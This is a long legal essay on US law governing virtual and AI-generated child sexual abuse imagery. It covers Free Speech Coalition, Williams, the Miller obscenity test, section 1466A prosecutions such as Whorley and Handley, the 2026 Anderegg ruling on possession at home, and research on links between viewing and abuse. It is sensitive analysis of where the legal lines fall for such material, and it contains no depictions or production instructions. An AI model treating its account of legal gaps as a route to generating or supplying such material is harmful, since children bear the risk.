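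Both sides were speculating. The Supreme Court's *United States v. Williams* (2008), a later ruling on the law that replaced the 1996 Act, quotes a finding by Congress that there was "no substantial evidence" that any of the images then in circulation had been made without abusing real children. Virtual imaging was still too expensive. Kennedy's prediction also depends on buyers caring only about appearance, and a collector who wants a record of real abuse would not accept a substitute.

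The last argument was that if virtual images looked exactly like photographs, defendants could always claim that their pictures were virtual, and prosecutors might be unable to prove otherwise beyond a reasonable doubt. A defendant named Kimbrough had already tried this defense in the 1990s. Prosecutors defeated him partly by producing some of the original magazines the images had been scanned from, but officials warned Congress that this method would not work for pictures newer than the software that could make virtual images.

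Kennedy summarised the argument as a claim that the government may ban protected speech in order to ban unprotected speech, and said that this "turns the First Amendment upside down". He also saw serious difficulties in making defendants prove that their speech was lawful, because someone who merely owns a picture may not know who made it or how. The 1996 Act also had no defence for a person who could prove that an image was wholly virtual, and there was no reason to convict that person if the purpose was to stop guilty people from escaping conviction by falsely claiming that their images were virtual.

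### The separate opinions

Justice Clarence Thomas supplied the sixth vote on virtual images, but he thought the argument about proof might succeed in future. He noted that the government had found defendants who claimed their images were computer-generated, but none who had been acquitted on that basis. If technology eventually made the laws against real CSAM impossible to enforce, he thought the government might be able to restrict a narrow category of lawful images, perhaps with a defence for people who could show that no child was involved. Kennedy, by contrast, had objected in principle to banning protected speech for this purpose.

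O'Connor would have upheld the ban on wholly virtual images. She read "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from", which would exclude cartoons and statues but still cover realistic computer images. Congress's findings repeatedly used the phrase "virtually indistinguishable", and judges normally prefer a reading that keeps a law constitutional. She accepted that perhaps no defendant had yet succeeded by falsely claiming that images were virtual, but thought Congress did not have to wait for that. She cited the 2001 computer-animated film *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* as evidence of how fast the technology was advancing.

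O'Connor also found a gap in the majority's reasoning. The films Kennedy named all had live adult actors. They showed that a ban on images of young-looking adults was overbroad, and she agreed with him about that. But the challengers had not named a single wholly computer-generated work that had serious value and fell under the ban. Kennedy's best answer is that he didn't need an example, because if non-obscene virtual images are protected speech as a class, every prosecution for possessing them punishes protected speech.

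O'Connor agreed with the majority that the connection between virtual images and abuse was too weak to remove their First Amendment protection, but she concluded that the ban met strict scrutiny because of the same risks of grooming, encouragement and failed prosecutions. These are separate legal questions, so her answers don't contradict each other. They are still in some tension, because the government normally needs strong evidence to meet strict scrutiny, and much of her argument rested on what computers might soon be able to do.

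Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, and Justice Antonin Scalia joined most of the opinion. Both justices also joined the part of O'Connor's opinion on virtual images. Rehnquist thought that Congress had aimed only at hard-core material and that the majority should have tried to read the Act narrowly before striking it down. *Traffic* and *American Beauty* both came out after the Act took effect, and he argued effectively that their makers would have filmed them differently if the law had really threatened them.

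That is good evidence that major studios were not frightened, but weaker evidence about the painter and the photographer in this case, who had fewer resources and said they had withheld work. Corn-Revere also notes that Rehnquist never directly addressed the majority's main premise, that the special rule for child pornography exists because making it involves abuse.

### A criticism and a defence

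In the 2007 article *Ashcroft, Virtual Child Pornography and First Amendment Jurisprudence*, Liu argues that the majority misunderstood the Court's own precedents. Liu distinguishes direct harm, which the child in a picture suffers, from indirect harm, which other children suffer when the picture helps someone to abuse them. In Liu's view, the Court treated preventing both harms as a compelling interest in *Ferber* and *Osborne*. Virtual images cause no direct harm, but Liu argues that their potential to cause indirect harm should have been enough to justify a ban.

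Liu is right that the Court had cared about children outside the picture. But in *Ferber* the Court was concerned about children whom producers might abuse to make the next film, which is a different risk from a viewer abusing someone after watching. For the risk from viewers, Liu relies mainly on *Osborne*, which concerned photographs of real boys. In *Ferber*, the Court also expressly left other depictions protected. Liu acknowledges that passage and describes it as an inconsistency that could let virtual images back in. It is at least as plausible that the justices meant what they wrote. Liu also concedes that the majority was legitimately concerned about how much the two clauses covered.

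Corn-Revere's defence of the ruling begins with a weakness in the 1996 Act. The Senate report, though not the Act, said Congress did not intend to ban non-obscene images of adults who looked like minors. But if a virtual image can be used to persuade a child to take part in sex, so can an image of a young-looking adult. Congress had therefore justified the ban by a harm that also came from material it did not want to ban. Corn-Revere prefers the majority's line because it follows from the reason for having a special category, which is the abuse of actual children.

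This defence explains why a rule based on indirect harm, meaning what an image might lead someone to do, is hard to limit. An innocent family photograph or a novel might also encourage an abuser. But the defence does not resolve Thomas's concern about whether courts could still convict people who had recordings of real abuse.

### "Indistinguishable from"

The ruling left Congress free to ban obscene images that only appear to show a child. Two weeks later, Attorney General John Ashcroft announced a new bill, which soon passed the House of Representatives. Milstead quotes one congressman who complained that the courts jailed women over library fines but told pornographers they were "free to continue to make child pornography on computers".

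Congress finally enacted the PROTECT Act in 2003, which introduced the current "indistinguishable from" clause and limited it to digital and computer images. The Act also created a separate offence for obscene images of children, real or invented. The new definition largely followed the reading that O'Connor had favoured and government lawyers had urged on the Court in 2001. When this wording appeared in the first bill, Corn-Revere predicted trouble because the majority had heard and rejected the argument about indistinguishable images.

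The more important change was a new affirmative defence, meaning one the defendant has to prove. Even if a computer image meets the new definition, the defendant can avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to make it, or that everyone in it was an adult. Unlike the 1996 defence, this one also covers possession. It does not apply to morphed images of an identifiable child.

The resulting test is based on how an image looks, but at trial it can come to depend on where the image came from. This may work well for a defendant who made the image and kept the files, but it is much less useful to someone who downloaded it from a stranger. Kennedy raised this problem when he questioned moving the burden of proof to the defendant, and the change of wording does not remove it. Some courts continued to require the prosecution to prove that a child was real, as the Ninth Circuit did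 in 2007.

### A crime of offering and asking

Congress also rewrote the "conveys the impression" clause as an offence of pandering and soliciting. It is now a crime to knowingly advertise, promote, present, distribute or solicit material in a way that reflects the belief, or is intended to make someone else believe, that it shows an actual minor in sexually explicit conduct. The same applies to obscene depictions of minors, including virtual ones. The offence carried a sentence of five to 20 years.

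The test case began in April 2004, when Michael Williams offered in a public chat room to swap sexual pictures of children. A Secret Service agent was also in the room. Williams later posted a link to pictures of real children, and agents found more at his home. He pleaded guilty but kept the right to challenge the pandering charge. The Eleventh Circuit struck down the offence, and in 2008 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two.

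Scalia wrote for the majority that the offence concerns the speech that introduces material into a distribution network, and that the material need not exist. A person who asks an undercover officer for CSAM is guilty even if the officer has none, and so is someone who advertises a virtual image as a picture of a real child. But a person who offers a non-obscene virtual image and describes it as virtual commits no offence under this provision.

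The majority considered this constitutional because the First Amendment does not protect offers to make illegal transactions, whether or not they involve money. A mistake about the facts is no excuse. A dealer who sells baking powder believing it is cocaine can still be guilty of an attempted drug sale, and Scalia saw no reason to treat someone who wrongly believes he is selling CSAM more leniently.

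He kept the offence fairly narrow. The defendant must actually believe, or intend someone else to believe, that the material is of the prohibited kind. The offence covers only speech that accompanies or seeks a transfer from one person to another, so arguing that child pornography should be legal remains protected. The explicit content must also actually meet the legal definition, so a harmless photograph of a child in the bath does not become criminal because someone thinks it is lewd. An online shop would not commit the offence by selling a Hollywood film with teenage characters, since neither the shop nor its customers believe that children performed sexual acts on camera.

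According to SCOTUSblog's *More on United States v. Williams*, the justices disagreed mainly about how the law would apply to simulated material in other cases. Justice David Souter, who dissented with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, accepted that Congress could punish offers and requests that did not refer to any existing picture. He objected to punishing those that referred to an existing picture that might be virtual. Prosecutors who could not prove that a real child was involved could charge the defendant with offering the picture instead. Souter thought this would make the protection in *Free Speech Coalition* meaningless.

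Scalia replied that virtual material would be "as available as ever", provided people offered and sought it as virtual. That answer works for an honest artist or seller, at least when the work is not obscene. It does not fully address Souter's point about proof, because the offence allows a conviction without evidence that a child was real. However, the person Souter wanted to protect believes that a picture records the abuse of a child and tries to pass it on. It is hard to see what such a person contributes to public discussion.

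Souter was more persuasive about whether Congress needed the new offence. The government had again claimed that virtual images would make prosecutions impossible, and again nobody could cite an acquittal that could reasonably be attributed to a defence that the images were virtual. In 2006, 95.1% of defendants in concluded federal child pornography cases were convicted, compared with 96.9% in 1996. Only 0.4% went to trial and avoided conviction. Souter added that he would be willing to reconsider *Ferber* if technology left no other effective way to protect children. Even the Court's strongest defender of the line drawn in 2002 therefore did not regard it as permanent.

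A rule like the one in *Williams* is useful when the words of a request are visible but it is unclear where the material came from, as is usually the case for an AI model. A developer can tell the model to refuse anyone who asks where to find recordings of real abuse or for help writing an advertisement for them. The model does not have to establish whether the recordings exist, and it makes no difference if they turn out to be fake.

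The same rule helps little with fiction. A person who asks for a story about an invented child isn't claiming that the child is real, and the rule in *Williams* doesn't cover openly invented material unless it is obscene. The rule also requires an offer or request to transfer material to another person, so it doesn't cover someone who makes an image and keeps it. A developer that wants its model to refuse sexual stories about invented children needs a different justification.

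Relying on how people describe what they want is also a problem. When a seller calls a picture real or virtual, the description matters because the buyer learns something about a picture that already exists. When someone asks a model for a new scene, there is no scene yet, and the model may write almost the same text whether the user calls it fiction, a memoir or a case study.

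## What can obscenity law reach when no child exists?

*Free Speech Coalition* left Congress free to ban invented images of children if they are obscene, so obscenity law is the main tool US prosecutors have against a drawing, computer image or story that involves no real child. Courts developed it for books and films about adults, and a jury can apply it without knowing how a work was made.

### The three questions in *Miller*

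The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but for the next sixteen years no stable majority of justices agreed on what obscenity was. In 1966, three justices proposed requiring prosecutors to prove that a work was "utterly without redeeming social value", which meant proving a negative. From 1967, the Court reversed a conviction whenever at least five justices, each applying their own test, thought the First Amendment protected the material. It decided 31 cases this way.

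In *Miller v. California* (1973), five Supreme Court justices finally agreed on a test for obscenity. The defendant had mailed advertisements for illustrated sex books to people who had not asked for them. Under Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion, material is obscene only if it appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. Because the law also had to define the sexual conduct in advance, Burger expected the test to limit prosecutions to "hard core" material and give sellers fair warning.

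Jurors answer the questions about prurience and offensiveness by their own community's standards, because Burger thought the country was too big and diverse for a single national standard. The test refers to the "average person" so that jurors don't judge a work by its effect on unusually sensitive people, as an English court had allowed in 1868. But Burger left room for a different approach to material aimed at what he called "a deviant group". Otherwise, a defendant could argue that a sexual picture of a child cannot appeal to the average person's prurient interest, because the average person finds it repellent.

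Local standards cause problems for works that circulate nationally, because a publisher who cannot control where a book ends up has to worry about the strictest jury in the country. Milstead argues that the test, which once judged a work by the most susceptible person, now in effect judges it by the most susceptible community. Burger defended local standards on the ground that a national standard would also suppress speech, by keeping some works out of places willing to tolerate them.

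Burger left open whose opinion of a work's value should count, and the Supreme Court settled that in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987). Two adult bookshop attendants in Rockford, Illinois, had sold magazines to detectives, and the trial judges had told both juries to apply the standards of ordinary adults in the state to every part of the obscenity test. Justice White held that this was wrong for the question of value. Jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, and the answer does not vary with local taste. A work can pass even if only a minority of people see value in it.

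Justice Scalia joined that part of the opinion but had little faith in it. He thought it "quite impossible" to assess literary or artistic value objectively, since accomplished people have found literature in Dada and art in a copy of a soup can. The dissenters worried that jurors might assume that the many people who saw no value in a book were more reasonable than the few who did. Justice Harry Blackmun replied that the majority's wording ruled this out. The wording does exclude that assumption, but a juror who has never liked experimental fiction still has to imagine a reasonable person who does.

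A jury must judge prurience and value by the work as a whole, so it may not convict a bookseller because of one explicit chapter in a serious novel. For the same reason, a quotation from Voltaire at the front does not protect an otherwise obscene book. The rule is easiest to apply to a bound book or a finished film. A single drawing may be a complete work or one panel of a long comic, and the value a reasonable person finds in it could depend on whether the jury considers the drawing alone or the whole comic.

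### Owning what nobody may supply

*Stanley v. Georgia*, the 1969 case that Clyde Osborne relied on, protects even obscene material inside the home. Police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house. According to the *Anderegg* opinion, the justices overturned his conviction based on the privacy of the home and a right to receive information and ideas, whatever their social worth. They said the government "has no business telling a man" what to read or watch when he is alone at home.

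The Supreme Court repeatedly rejected the argument that if people may own obscene films, someone must be allowed to supply them. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), it held that *Stanley* gave nobody a right to deliver obscene material to willing customers. Another 1971 case allowed customs officers to seize such material at the border, and in 1973 the Court applied the same rule to imports for private use. It compared these imports to illegal drugs, which the government may keep out of the country even if someone intends to take them at home. In two more cases that year, it held that Congress could ban the transport of obscene material between states and that no right of privacy protected commerce in it.

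People therefore have a right to keep material that nobody may lawfully sell, post or import. This right is most useful to someone who made the material at home and never shared it. A company that sends obscene text or images to a customer is a supplier, so *Stanley* does not protect the company, even if the decision protects the customer.

Courts disagree about whether the right still applies if the material once crossed a state line. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), Judge James Gritzner of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa held that it does not. The Seventh Circuit disagreed in *Anderegg*, partly because the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The Seventh Circuit's reading seems better, since few possessions in an American home come entirely from one state.

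### Section 1466A

The PROTECT Act's separate offence for obscene images of children is section 1466A of the U.S. Code's Title 18, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It covers a visual depiction "of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting", and prosecutors do not have to prove that the minor exists. They must show a link with interstate or foreign commerce, but it is enough that someone made the picture with materials that had crossed a state line.

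The section treats simple possession as a less serious offence than producing, distributing or receiving the material. Both carry the same penalties as the corresponding CSAM offences, so a person who receives an obscene cartoon faces the same sentencing range as one who receives a recording of real abuse. The only special defence to possession comes from the 1996 Act and covers people who had fewer than three items and promptly destroyed or reported them.

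Prosecutors can prove either offence in two ways. Under the obscenity branch, they must show that the picture depicts a minor in sexually explicit conduct and meets the full *Miller* test. Under the value-only branch, the picture must show, or appear to show, a minor in one of several listed sexual acts, and it must lack serious value. The jury does not have to find that it appeals to a prurient interest or is patently offensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* describes how the PROTECT Act again banned some material that is not obscene, and the value-only branch is one example.

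### Must the child in a drawing exist?

In March 2004, staff at a public job centre in Richmond, Virginia, found Dwight Whorley printing anime-style sexual cartoons of children. He was on probation for downloading CSAM five years earlier. A jury convicted him on 74 counts, which covered 20 cartoons (each charged under two laws), 14 photographs of real children and 20 e-mails. He received 20 years in prison.

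In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Whorley* (2008), Whorley argued that the obscenity branch applied only to real minors because it refers simply to "a minor", while the value-only branch refers to an image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor". The majority answered that Congress had listed cartoons by name and had expressly provided that the minor need not exist. *Free Speech Coalition* did not help him either, because it concerned images that were not obscene.

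Judge Roger Gregory dissented on the wording of section 1466A, but he agreed that a cartoon of an invented child can be obscene. He would have upheld Whorley's convictions for the same cartoons under an older obscenity law. All three judges therefore accepted that the First Amendment permits punishment for obscene drawings even when no real child was involved.

The Eighth Circuit has reached the same conclusion twice. In *United States v. Buie* (2019), it rejected a challenge to the possession offence as written, because the obscenity branch covers only obscene depictions. Eddie Seaton then argued that the law was unconstitutional as applied to him because the three anime images on his computer did not show real children. The court replied in *Seaton* (October 2025) that obscene images are unprotected whether the children are real or fictional. Neither ruling means that every defendant must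 lose. *Buie* concerned the statute as written, which left room for a claim like the one in *Anderegg* about a particular defendant's private possession at home.

Christopher Handley, the defendant in the Iowa case, argued that cartoon characters have no age and that two viewers might guess very different ages for the same character. Judge Gritzner did not think this made the law too vague. He reasoned that "minor" has a clear meaning and that a jury unsure about a character's age must acquit, because the prosecution has to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. This protects defendants in close cases but gives artists little advance guidance on how old a character has to look.

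### Can Congress skip part of the test?

Handley's case began in May 2006, when customs officers opened a package addressed to his home in Glenwood, Iowa. According to the Justice Department, it contained seven books of Japanese comics, or manga, with drawings of the sexual abuse of children. Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A without specifying which branch they were using, and he asked the judge to dismiss the case.

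The government defended the value-only branch with a theory it called "per se obscenity". It argued that the listed acts were so extreme that any picture of a minor engaged in them would be prurient and patently offensive, so a jury did not need to decide those questions. At the hearing, the government's lawyers acknowledged that the theory came from Justice Department briefs and that no court had yet adopted it.

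Gritzner had two main reasons for rejecting the argument that the acts are always obscene. First, the obscenity branch covers the same acts but still requires the jury to find obscenity, which would be pointless if they were always obscene. Second, the U.S. Supreme Court had held in 1977 that prurience and offensiveness are questions of fact for a jury, which a legislature cannot answer in advance. He concluded that the government may ban pornography only if it is obscene or involves real minors. The value-only branch required neither, so he held it overbroad.

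The Eleventh Circuit (2011) upheld the same branch in a case with a real victim. The defendant, Dean, pleaded guilty to producing and possessing child pornography and received 30 years in prison. According to the case summary *Dean* (2011), the judges accepted that the branch covered some speech that was not child pornography, such as an explicit film of Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Lolita*. They did not consider this overbreadth substantial compared with the law's legitimate uses. The example is strange, since a jury could convict the makers of such a film only after finding that it had no serious value.

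Gritzner was more convincing about the jury's role. If Congress can declare a class of pictures obscene, it can remove two of the three safeguards in *Miller* whenever it is confident how a jury would decide. But he did not estimate how much protected speech the branch would punish, as an overbreadth claim normally requires. The amount may be small, because few pictures would show one of the listed acts, lack serious value and still not be obscene. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling also carries more weight, because federal trial judges in Alabama, Florida and Georgia must follow it, while no other court has to follow Gritzner's.

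The decision made little difference to Handley, because the obscenity branch covered the same books. He argued that they were serious art by accomplished professionals, lawful and widely available in Japan. The government replied that he was free to persuade a jury that they had serious value "in the Southern District of Iowa", although under *Pope* a work's value does not depend on the district. Gritzner left it for trial to decide whether the books had serious value.

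The Justice Department (2009) announced in May 2009 that Handley had pleaded guilty to one count of possession under the obscenity branch, so there was no trial. Anime News Network's *Glenwood Iowa man sentenced to six month imprisonment* (2010) reprinted the announcement of his sentence in February 2010. His case is unusual because the charges concerned only drawings. Whorley and Seaton were also convicted over images of real children, so their cases are a poor guide to how often prosecutors would pursue someone who owned only fiction.

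### Stories and messages

Section 1466A covers only visual depictions. To prosecute someone over a written story, the government has to use general obscenity laws such as section 1462, which bans sending or receiving obscene books, letters and other writings through a carrier or an online service. These laws don't mention children or fiction. Courts treat a story about an invented child like any other writing about sex, and the prosecution must satisfy all three parts of the *Miller* test.

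The Supreme Court confirmed that words alone can be obscene in *Kaplan v. California*, decided the same day as *Miller*. A bookshop owner had sold a book made up almost entirely of explicit descriptions of sex, with very little plot. Burger acknowledged that books have a preferred place in American law, but held that obscenity can take the form of "the written and oral description of conduct". He saw no reason to give a book immunity just because it had no pictures.

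This rule extended even to Whorley's e-mails, which contained sexual fantasies about children and had no pictures attached. By his account, another consenting adult wrote most of them and he wrote only one. Relying on *Kaplan*, the Fourth Circuit rejected his lawyer's argument that text alone cannot be obscene. Chief District Judge James Jones, who supplied the second vote, admitted to "some disquiet" about these convictions but noted that Whorley had not disputed on appeal that the e-mails were obscene under the *Miller* test.

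The ruling is narrower than it first appears because the judges decided that an e-mail can be obscene but did not examine whether these e-mails were. Stanford CIS (2009) notes that the majority upheld the convictions without analysing the text for artistic or literary merit.

Gregory would have overturned the convictions for the e-mails. He accepted that words can be obscene, but thought private fantasies exchanged by adults were protected speech. Nobody had used the e-mails to approach a child, and writing them had harmed no child. He named respected works that deal with incest or with adults' sexual interest in children, including *Lolita*, Alice Walker's *The Color Purple* and William Faulkner's *Absalom, Absalom!*. He warned that an author who e-mailed the relevant passages to a willing reader could face prosecution.

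The warning is overstated for a famous novel, because a defence lawyer could put the whole book in front of the jury. Gregory's point about unfinished writing is stronger, because Whorley's correspondence had been interrupted and nobody could tell what it would have become. *Miller* requires a jury to judge prurience and value in the work as a whole, but the majority did not explain what counts as the whole work when the evidence is a series of messages. A language model's reply in a chat is much more like one of those e-mails than like a published novel.

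The Fourth Circuit refused to rehear *United States v. Whorley* in 2009. In the order, Judge Gregory argued that the consequences for free speech were serious enough for the court to consider the point Whorley's lawyer had missed. The reply to him was that Whorley had broken the obscenity laws and that acting on sexual fantasies did not excuse him.

In *United States v. Arthur* (2022), the Fifth Circuit upheld Thomas Arthur's convictions over written stories about the sexual abuse of children, which he published on a website that charged for access. The case also involved drawings, and the Eighth Circuit later cited it in *Seaton* for the rule that the child in a drawing need not exist. Arthur's position was weaker in one respect than that of Whorley, a private correspondent, because Arthur sold the material to the public, and the Supreme Court had refused after *Stanley* to protect such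 sales.

The law explains much of why prosecutions over text remain rare. Section 1462 carries at most five years for a first offence, while each cartoon that Whorley received exposed him, as a repeat offender, to between 15 and 40 years under section 1466A. A prosecutor who has pictures as well as stories therefore gains little by charging the stories too. It is also harder to win a conviction on stories, because almost any narrative has characters and themes that an expert can discuss. Whorley's lawyers called a literature specialist who had written a dissertation on incest in twentieth-century fiction. Under *Stanley*, a person who writes such a story at home and keeps it there has committed no obscenity offence. The writer risks prosecution once they send it to someone, and the risk is greatest for a person who sells such stories openly.

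### Serious work and uncertain verdicts

The *Miller* obscenity test protects serious fiction better than the other tests do. A jury that finds serious value in a work must acquit, however explicit the work is and however much the jurors dislike it. A novelist who writes honestly and graphically about abuse therefore has a real defence. This holds even for unpopular work because, under *Pope*, a local majority does not decide what has value. The *Ferber* rule has no exception for serious value, and neither did the ban that the Supreme Court struck down in 2002.

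A novelist cannot be sure in advance whether a court will find a book obscene. Justice William Brennan wrote the 1957 opinion that put obscenity outside the First Amendment, but by 1973 he had concluded that no definition could reliably separate it from protected speech. He complained that nobody could say with certainty that a work was obscene until five justices had said so. In *Miller*, Burger agreed that the uncertainty had caused trouble and hoped that the new test would reduce it. He also accepted that two juries might reach different verdicts on the same material, and regarded this as a normal consequence of having juries.

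Defendants bear most of that burden. Whorley claimed he had not known that cartoons and text could be illegal, but the Fourth Circuit called the argument frivolous because ignorance of the law is no defence. Handley had to predict what jurors in Iowa would think of books sold openly in Japan. He avoided the risk of a longer sentence by pleading guilty, but this also meant that no jury decided whether the books had serious value.

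Appeals do not remove much of the uncertainty. Burger had defended the test partly by arguing that appeals courts would review obscenity findings independently. In *Seaton*, however, the Eighth Circuit viewed the evidence in the light most favourable to the verdict and asked only whether a reasonable jury could have found the images obscene. It covered the whole *Miller* test in a few sentences, said the jury could distinguish the images from the books and films Seaton had cited, and did not discuss whether the images came from a longer work. Another jury could reasonably acquit on the same three images.

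## Has generative AI undone the reasoning of 2002?

When the Supreme Court decided *Free Speech Coalition*, convincing virtual images were rare and expensive. Anyone with a good laptop can now make thousands of them. On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *United States v. Anderegg* that existing precedent forbids the government from punishing someone for keeping such images at home, and that only the Supreme Court can change this.

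### The charges against Steven Anderegg

Judge Lee (2026) traces *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* to a report that Meta sent in October 2023 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US tip line for suspected CSAM. An Instagram user had sent images that looked computer-generated to a minor's account and explained in messages that he made them with Stable Diffusion. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg, a Wisconsin man whose résumé described him as a software engineer with experience of AI models. Citing a court filing, The Independent reports that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them CSAM.

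When the Justice Department announced the arrest in May 2024, the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". Prosecutors were more careful in court, where they relied on section 1466A, the obscenity offence that applies even if the child does not exist, and conceded that nobody could link the images to an actual child.

Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring such images to someone under sixteen. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, a case summary for law students, Anderegg challenged the production and possession charges, claiming a right to make and keep obscene material at home. The trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge and let the other three go ahead. The government appealed the dismissal.

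### Why the possession charge failed

The Seventh Circuit first had to decide whether the case fell under *Stanley*, which protects the possession of obscene material at home. The government argued that it did not, because Anderegg had used interstate commerce. Prosecutors planned to prove that his computer had travelled between states and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. In the full opinion, which LAW.co reprints, Lee replied that the commerce requirement gives Congress the power to legislate and has little to do with what makes the conduct wrong. At the hearing, the government had also conceded that this charge rested solely on what Anderegg possessed in his home.

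The government's other argument relied on a sentence in *Williams*, where the Supreme Court had said that the government may not criminalise merely possessing obscene material "involving adults". Its lawyers inferred that obscene material involving children has no protection, even at home. Lee thought the sentence only reflected the usual distinction between obscenity and CSAM. The result in *Stanley* had depended on where the films were, regardless of what they showed.

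The judges then had to decide whether to treat Anderegg's images like real CSAM, which a state may ban people from possessing even at home under *Osborne*, or like other obscenity. *Osborne* did not directly apply because there was no real child. But the Supreme Court had said in *Stanley* that there might be compelling reasons to ban the possession of some other material, and the government argued that protecting real children was one. It relied on the four risks Kennedy had considered in 2002: grooming, encouragement of abuse, the market for real CSAM and the difficulty of proving that a child is real. Lee concluded that the Supreme Court had already rejected all four. On the link between images and abuse, he found the same arguments in the government's new brief as in its 2001 brief, with no further support.

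The government's best reply was that the 1996 Act had banned images that were not obscene, while this charge covered only obscene ones. A reason too weak to justify banning protected speech might still justify banning speech that has no protection outside the home. Lee mentioned this difference only briefly. His conclusion still seems right for the arguments about grooming and encouragement, because Kennedy had found the connection between images and abuse too remote, and an image's obscenity does not make that connection closer.

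The argument about proof is harder to dismiss in this way. Kennedy answered it by saying that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. But obscene images are unlawful to sell, send or import, and they are lawful to keep only because of *Stanley*. Kennedy's principle may not protect them as strongly as it protects a film that anyone may show in a cinema.

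The government also urged the judges to look beyond *Free Speech Coalition* because of its age. This argument had some support in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In that 2025 case, the Supreme Court upheld state laws requiring pornography websites to check visitors' ages, and remarked on how primitive the internet had been in 2002. Lee quoted a different passage, in which the Court wrote that precedents do not lose their force "simply because technology has changed so dramatically". He admitted misgivings about the result, but a court of appeals must follow Supreme Court precedent even when it doubts the reasoning.

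### Who benefits from the ruling

Anderegg still faces three charges. Two are for sending images to other people, which *Stanley* has never protected. The law is less clear on the third, production. The government appealed only the dismissal of the possession charge, so the Seventh Circuit did not decide whether a person may make an obscene virtual image at home.

If the production charge stands, the ruling protects very few people, because anyone who has such an image either made it or got it from someone else, and section 1466A punishes both producing and receiving. The difference between those offences and possession also depends on how the software works. Anderegg ran the generator on his own laptop, but someone who uses an online service receives each image from a company's servers, which raises the question of commerce again. The right to possess would mainly help a defendant when prosecutors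 could not prove how the images reached the device.

Another federal court has been less receptive to the constitutional argument. In February 2026, a jury in Ohio convicted Cody Prater of receiving and possessing both real CSAM and AI-generated images. The Justice Department's press release, *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*, reports that the trial judge had rejected Prater's First Amendment challenge, ruling that the Constitution does not protect receiving or possessing obscene AI-generated images of child abuse. That decision came six months before *Anderegg*, and Ohio is outside the Seventh Circuit. The release also quotes a Homeland Security official as saying the verdict showed "no distinction under the law" between real and AI-generated material. That overstated the law, since non-obscene virtual images were still protected and the jury had convicted Prater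 of separate offences for the two kinds of material.

The Supreme Court is more likely to review a case when courts disagree, but the justices usually look for disagreement between appeals courts. In *Anderegg*, the government's normal 90 days to request review ran until 23 November 2026, and a justice can extend the deadline by up to 60 days. It is unclear whether the government asked for review, more time or a rehearing. Another defendant, Eddie Seaton, had already tried to raise the wider issue in March 2026, when *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to consider his conviction under section 1466A. The petition described the image as a hand-drawn cartoon with no "real looking person", so his case is a poor test of what photorealistic software has changed.

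Lee also wrote a separate concurrence, which Judge Joshua Kolar joined and Judge Doris Pryor did not. In it, Lee asked for "additional guidance from the Supreme Court" if an appropriate case arises, a more modest request than asking the justices to overrule *Free Speech Coalition*. Lee cited Justice Thomas's suggestion in 2002 that the government might be able to restrict some lawful images if technology made the laws against real CSAM unenforceable, and wrote that some experts think this may now have happened. Lee also cited testimony and statements from NCMEC about the burden on investigators. These are good evidence that AI-generated images take up police time, but Thomas was concerned about prosecutors losing cases, and Lee did not identify one they had lost.

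*Anderegg* could not test Thomas's concern anyway, because the government had conceded that no real child was depicted. Nobody was using doubts about the images to escape conviction for possessing real CSAM. A better test would be a case in which a defendant claimed that apparently real images were synthetic and prosecutors could not disprove it.

### Does viewing lead to abuse?

The government's most direct argument for a ban is that virtual images encourage abuse. GZERO Media's *US Justice Department vows to bring more cases against AI-generated CSAM* reports that James Silver, who led the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Reuters he worried about "the normalization of this". The idea is plausible but difficult to test, because people who commit abuse may seek out the images due to an interest they already had.

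The Seventh Circuit looked at some of the research and called the results "inconclusive". In a footnote reprinted by LAW.co, the judges cited a 2021 report by the US Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines. According to the report, 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had engaged in aggravating conduct before or at the same time as that offence. This large overlap does not show which behaviour caused the other. The figure also covers only people who were caught and convicted, who may differ from other viewers.

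By contrast, the Commission concluded in its 2012 report that most research then available did not show that viewing CSAM causes people without other risk factors to commit sex offences. In some studies of offenders already assessed as low-risk, how often they used pornography did not appear to predict reoffending. The judges also quoted a 2009 article on deviant sexual fantasies, in which the psychologist Kevin Williams and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear whether fantasies encouraged the behaviour or replayed things people had already done, or whether something else, such as sex drive, produced both.

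These findings concern real CSAM, other pornography or fantasies, and the research predates current image generators. They are therefore weak evidence that AI-generated images are harmless, just as the 43.9% figure is weak evidence that such images are dangerous.

Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, make a fuller case for harm, describing two ways synthetic images could lead someone into offending. A person who compulsively watches legal pornography might get used to it and look for something more extreme. Someone with a sexual interest in children who has so far avoided illegal material might try synthetic images because they seem safe, and gradually lose the inhibitions that had kept them from offending.

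The three researchers rely partly on a 2022 study of CSAM users by Insoll and colleagues for evidence of escalation. Users who viewed CSAM more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek direct contact with children. Many also feared that their use would lead to escalation. These fears deserve attention because they come from users, but the main result is a correlation. People with the strongest sexual interest in children might both view more material and attempt contact more often, even if the viewing had no effect.

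Ó Ciardha and colleagues also discuss research that found the opposite association, such as a 2011 study by Diamond and colleagues. These studies linked greater availability of pornography, including CSAM, with lower rates of sexual offending across whole populations. They relied on natural experiments, in which researchers observe a change they did not control. Policing, reporting and social attitudes can change over the same period, so the studies cannot establish that the material prevented any abuse.

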